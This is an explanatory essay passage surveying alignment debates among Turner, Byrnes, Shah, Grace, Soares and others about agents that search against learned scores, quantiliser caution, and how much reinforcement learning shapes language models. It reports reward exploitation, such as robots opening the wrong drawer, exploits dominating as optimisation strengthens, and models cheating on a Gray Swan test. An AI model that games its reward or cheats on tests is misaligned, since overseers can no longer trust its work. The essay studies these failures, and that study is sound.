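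The results so far are mixed. In the maths experiments, the penalty raised peak accuracy, but correct solutions to a school maths problem look much alike, so the best answers were never very unfamiliar. Caution also did little harm in the protein experiments, where deliberately low estimates still led to working designs well beyond the training data. Segan and colleagues' study of a team game suggests that caution can do more harm, because a penalty on rare teams would have ruled out many good ones for little gain in accuracy.

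None of these experiments involved a technology with broad effects, where the possible benefit and error are both much larger. A designer could avoid rejecting some useful new designs by penalising unfamiliar effects rather than unfamiliar designs. The new painkiller would then pass, while chlorofluorocarbons would not, as long as the world model predicted their effect on the ozone layer. Experiments can also make an unfamiliar effect familiar, so a system might explore in small trials and be cautious about wider use, at least where small trials reveal the effect.

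Whoever runs the system will be tempted to make it less cautious. Suppose a harm occurs once in a million actions under the trusted distribution, and a user lowers a quantiliser's $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001. The results improve on nearly every job, while the upper bound on the risk of harm per job rises from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. A user who runs 100 independent jobs at the new setting has at least a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and may reasonably conclude that the old setting was too strict. Across ten thousand such users, the upper bound on the expected number of harms rises from 100 to 1,000. Yudkowsky expects programmers to feel the same pressure, and to turn off a very cautious system's restrictions in cases that look safe. The search could then exploit any mistake in how they defined "safe".

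## Must a capable agent search this hard against a learned objective?

All these restraints limit a system that picks whatever scores best. The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks designers shouldn't start with such a system. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he argues that building a scoring function an agent can't exploit is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

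Turner and Byrnes agree about machines like LeCun's, but they disagree about whether a capable agent has to work that way. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a scoring function that is secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the scoring function is somewhat smarter than the planner. He expects this problem even with simple goals such as planting flowers, so the complexity of human values isn't the main cause.

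### Two ways to care about schoolwork

Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school. Suppose she could make him care either about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or about working hard and behaving well. At first, both versions of the boy would act much the same.

The boy who cares about ratings picks the plan that his mental model of his mother rates highest. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model slightly overrates plans that put him near the gym, and he starts spending time there. When he is much cleverer, he discovers that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about the work has no reason to scribble the symbols, because doing so doesn't get any work done.

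This second boy still compares plans and sometimes overrates one, but Turner objects only to agents for which a high rating is the main or only aim. Turner defines a value as anything that regularly influences decisions. A liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet when hungry. Someone who lost one of these habits would still like sweets, whereas a single large error in a score can make an agent that maximises it choose badly.

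A thoughtful agent can also decide what to think about. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds could spend the next hour imagining arguments designed to fool it. It predicts that this would produce few diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing process instead. Turner concludes that such agents would try to avoid their own blind spots.

Turner sketches a program for an agent like this. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts one that is predicted to lead to more diamonds, repeating this until it can't find an improvement. Each search checks few changes, so it would rarely encounter a badly overrated one, but the risk adds up over many plans. The program is still a local search against a learned prediction, much like Byrnes's machine adjusting its film. Its safety therefore depends on how well the agent recognises its own errors, which is hard if its idea of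 a diamond is wrong.

One critic worried that an agent that gave up maximising would lose to a maximiser. Turner thinks the maximiser is more likely to lose, because it wastes effort defending its scoring function against its own search.

### Where would the values come from?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Turner had moved the problem to an earlier stage, because giving the agent its values can go wrong too. Trainers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real stones. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Neither agent would be trying to fool an evaluator. Similarly, if the hard-working boy's values were slightly wrong, he might value difficulty itself and enrol in harder and harder courses while his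 grades fell.

Byrnes similarly objected that the programmer's idea of a diamond may differ from the AI's, and that a plan exploiting the difference looks like a mistake to the programmer but a brilliant idea to the AI. Turner's account seems to remove this conflict only because it leaves out the programmer.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Shah partly agreed, and would be content with an AI that held his present values instead of the ones he might reach after long reflection. They disagree about whether the errors left by training would be as harmless as that difference or as bad as the quartz, and neither has a measurement that would settle it.

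Turner also separates an agent that seeks a high score from one that was only trained with a score. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that earned reward without producing an agent that thinks about reward. This distinction is useful, but training can exploit errors in the objective even when the agent isn't seeking a high score. The robots that learned to open the wrong drawer repeated actions their reward model had scored well, with no plan to fool it.

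Even so, Turner's approach would make the designers' job easier. They would need accurate scores for what the agent does during training, but not for every plan it could later imagine. People can inspect and relabel at least some of the training behaviour, but not all the plans the agent might come up with later.

### People as evidence

Turner's favourite evidence is ordinary affection. People who care about someone don't rate a trillion plans for that person's life and carry out the one with the highest rating, and Turner sees no reason why greater intelligence would make them start. He therefore doesn't believe that a person who loved his brother imperfectly would do terrible things to him after becoming much more intelligent, as would follow if any imperfection in a goal led to disaster under enough optimisation.

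This shows that an intelligent agent can care about something without searching for the most extreme way to satisfy its own judgement. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable person would do, because Turner relies on introspection and nobody has been that capable. Turner later called the presentation of this argument somewhat confused but still thought it worth publishing.

Someone with good values can also make a dangerous mistake. A reader suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that surgery would cure his distractions, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the boy could make such a mistake and said only that he wouldn't be looking for one. He also accepts that one motive can lead a person to think about a choice in a way that misleadingly appeals to another. For example, someone who wants a golden laptop may dwell on how buying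 it would help the economy, so that the purchase also appeals to their generosity.

Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and planning, and that people still often care about each other because evolution gave them an unusual reward function that nobody yet knows how to write. If so, people are evidence that the problem has a solution, but not that an ordinary training method will find it. This is why Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how human compassion arises.

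Human drives, such as the taste for sweet food, also fail in new surroundings. In a reply to Byrnes's 2023 post, Roman Leventov adds the examples of social media, pornography and cults. Despite these failures, most people still care about their families.

### Leventov's changes to LeCun's machine

Leventov thinks a mixture of selfish and social motives might be useful in a machine, as it seems to be in people, and suggests adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. It would record how much of a plan's appeal comes from the social terms in the cost function and how much from terms such as power and resources. The right balance depends on the task. A robot's plan for picking up a kitchen knife can reasonably depend mostly on saving energy, but its plan for the day should depend mostly on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If a plan depended on power or resources much more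 than usual, the machine would stop and reconsider it.

The controller might catch the power-seeking that Byrnes raised as a separate objection to LeCun, but it is less suited to catching errors in the social score. If the film with the strange texture gets 1,000 points from the Prosociality Score Model and 1 point from everything else, the controller would record 99.9% of the film's appeal as social. The controller is also supposed to react to completely new situations, which might catch the film, but a machine that invents things would meet new situations all the time.

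Leventov also proposed adding critics trained to check whether a plan reflects good ethics, psychology, game theory and so on. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code to write for this, even if a single person could decide what counted as good. Each critic would also be a learned objective, and together they would have the same limits as any other panel of judges.

Leventov doesn't claim any of this would be provably safe. The controller could fail, or the machine could tamper with it, and the extra critics would require an enormous amount of new science.

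### Would sensible people build a maximiser?

Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, expected sensible developers to avoid designs like the one in Yudkowsky's heroin story. He thought such a design would probably fail for many other reasons too. He therefore suggested, charitably, that AI researchers who dismiss the nearest unblocked strategy problem may not expect advanced systems to pursue explicit goals.

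Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano had approval-directed agents in mind. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly, without planning further ahead. Yudkowsky expected that these agents would also maximise something over a wide space once somebody worked out the details. Turner has the same worry. There are far fewer single actions than long plans, but the space is still enormous if an action can be a piece of writing. Turner expects that even some three-paragraph texts would fool the overseer badly.

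In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts for economic reasons that maximisers will become common. Grace points out that perfect maximisation is computationally impossible, so every real agent falls somewhere between a thermostat and an ideal maximiser. A robot could tidy a house by following a great many rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would usually get the job done, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so. If systems closer to the ideal do harm whenever their goal is slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something less ambitious, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. Grace adds that customers would probably still choose more ambitious systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

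Byrnes doubts that customers would be content with the tidy robot. People want machines that can plan and carry out long, original projects. If a system failed to develop long-term goals, Byrnes expects researchers would treat this as a defect and keep working until they fixed it. Some are already trying, including LeCun's company.

Byrnes also argues that being an imperfect maximiser does not make an agent safe. An agent can make mistakes and have inconsistent preferences without caring about people at all. In his example, a machine that pursued a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that pursued only paperclips. This argument is good if the goal itself is wrong, because even a moderate search may then find something harmful. It is less convincing for rare errors in a mostly good score, because a search that covers fewer options finds fewer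 such errors.

### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

Grace also questions how wrong a learned score would be. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because a goal that left out something like boredom might lead to a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but neural networks that learn from photographs hardly ever do, and Grace remembers only one obvious failure among many computer-generated faces. Grace thinks an AI that learned people's values that well might carry them out better than people do.

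Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was unimpressed, and asked to be told when the image that a network considers most face-like looks human. He was describing a different operation from image generation. A generator draws images that resemble its training photographs, whereas a planner that uses a network to judge its options looks for the one with the highest score. The images that Mordvintsev and colleagues made by maximising a classifier's output show how strange the result can be. One commenter compared this to writing a really good essay, which requires knowing what makes an essay good and not just having a supply of typical essays.

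Others defended Grace's comparison. Setting a face generator's random input to zero, roughly the middle of its range, produces an ordinary face. Future planners might likewise generate sensible plans directly instead of maximising a separate score.

The program behind Grace's faces complicates the dispute, because it did involve optimisation against a learned classifier. The classifier was trained to tell generated images from photographs, and a second network was trained to generate images that it would misclassify. This worked because the classifier kept learning too. Whenever the generator found a new way to exploit its errors, the classifier could train on those images alongside real photographs. A commenter predicted that the images would become weird if the classifier stopped learning while the generator continued. Optimisation against a learned score can therefore work well when the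 score keeps improving and correct examples are plentiful, as they are for faces, but there are no examples of good outcomes from technologies that don't exist yet.

### From imitation to search

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to imitate existing text, most of it by people, by predicting the next token. When it writes, it outputs tokens that it predicts are likely. In an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes describes this as turning an expectation directly into an action. An imitator can copy bad behaviour or mispredict what people would do, but it doesn't search for high-scoring options, so it has no special tendency to find ones that a score overrates.

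A commenter on *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* makes the same distinction. Language models have no built-in planning module, so their developers mainly have to worry about hostile inputs from users, but a strong reinforcement learning agent would itself search for inputs that exploit errors in its value function.

In practice, developers combine the two, and the formula from the drawer experiment shows how. It multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the answer's learned score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a very large $\beta$, the model simply imitates. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the imitator gives a useful answer (score 1) 10% of the time, an exploit (score 10) once in a million times, and a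 dull answer (score 0) otherwise.

| $\beta$ | Useful answer | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |

At first, optimisation makes the model more useful and the exploit stays rare, but then the exploit takes over quite suddenly. A modest change in $\beta$ can greatly change a model's behaviour, so knowing that the model is mostly an imitator isn't enough to predict what it will do.

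### How much does reinforcement learning shape current models?

LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. *How did large language models get that way* says this accurately described how developers used to train language models, but was outdated by 2025 and certainly by 2026. Outsiders don't know how much of training is now reinforcement learning. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, cites a guess that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards takes up about 20% of training compute. Byrnes had vaguely remembered a figure above 50%, but withdrew it because the source was unreliable.

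Byrnes argues that compute is a misleading measure of how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. A model can learn something from every token of human text, but a pass or fail at the end of a 10,000-token attempt conveys at most one bit. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning uses half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gets from training.

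Readers objected that some information matters much more than the rest. A model needs a lot of information to remember what every bakery is known for, but perhaps very little to acquire a goal. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that pretraining also teaches goal-like behaviour. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if it can use tools, that prediction can become an action.

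Small changes can also have large effects on long tasks. Byrnes considers a problem that requires twenty correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve it about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If training raises that figure to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes uses this to argue that reinforcement learning may only make existing skills more reliable, even when it seems to create new ones. By the same arithmetic, an exploit that takes twenty steps could go from practically impossible to common without the model learning any new steps.

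The evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives models new skills is mixed. One commenter recalled a paper in which the trained models did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models' best answer was usually better when both could try many times. Researchers at Nvidia reported that longer training can find solutions entirely absent from the original model, although Byrnes thinks they may have seen the twenty-step effect.

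Byrnes also points out that people can still read most of the reasoning that models write. If reinforcement learning had transformed a model completely, its notes might look as foreign to us as an expert mathematician's notes would to her teenage self. A commenter replied that readable notes can leave out much of what the model computes, and Byrnes accepted this, claiming only that the transformation isn't total. AlphaZero shows what a total transformation can look like. It taught itself chess and Go without human games to imitate, and within 72 hours it surpassed what players had learned over centuries.

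In the February 2026 interview, Byrnes expected language models to struggle in territory that people hadn't already explored. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October counts against a strong version of this claim. Byrnes had said that experts could quickly understand earlier AI results in mathematics using concepts they already had, and that those results were small steps compared with two centuries of number theory. Perhaps the refutation is also a small step in that sense, but it overturned a long-standing assumption.

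Tests of cheating suggest that later training strongly affects behaviour, however little information it adds. In the Gray Swan test described earlier, one of Google's models cheated far more often than one of OpenAI's. Both companies presumably pretrain on similar text, so most of the difference probably comes from later training, though the test can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other later training. Byrnes considers the cheating that does occur a bad sign, because a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning was enough to cause it.

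Byrnes's argument therefore still applies in part to language models. They don't normally choose their words as his planner would, by inventing plans and searching for the one that scores best. But selection for errors already happens whenever developers train a model against a learned reward or use such a reward to pick the model's best answer.

Byrnes expects a bigger change if models learn to keep updating their weights with knowledge they work out themselves, as people do over a lifetime. He doubts that language models will manage this, but thinks they would become less friendly and more ruthless if someone found a way. His prediction assumes that models would gain the new knowledge by pursuing results. A model that kept learning mainly by imitating people might stay more like them, but it would have nobody to imitate once it went beyond what people know.
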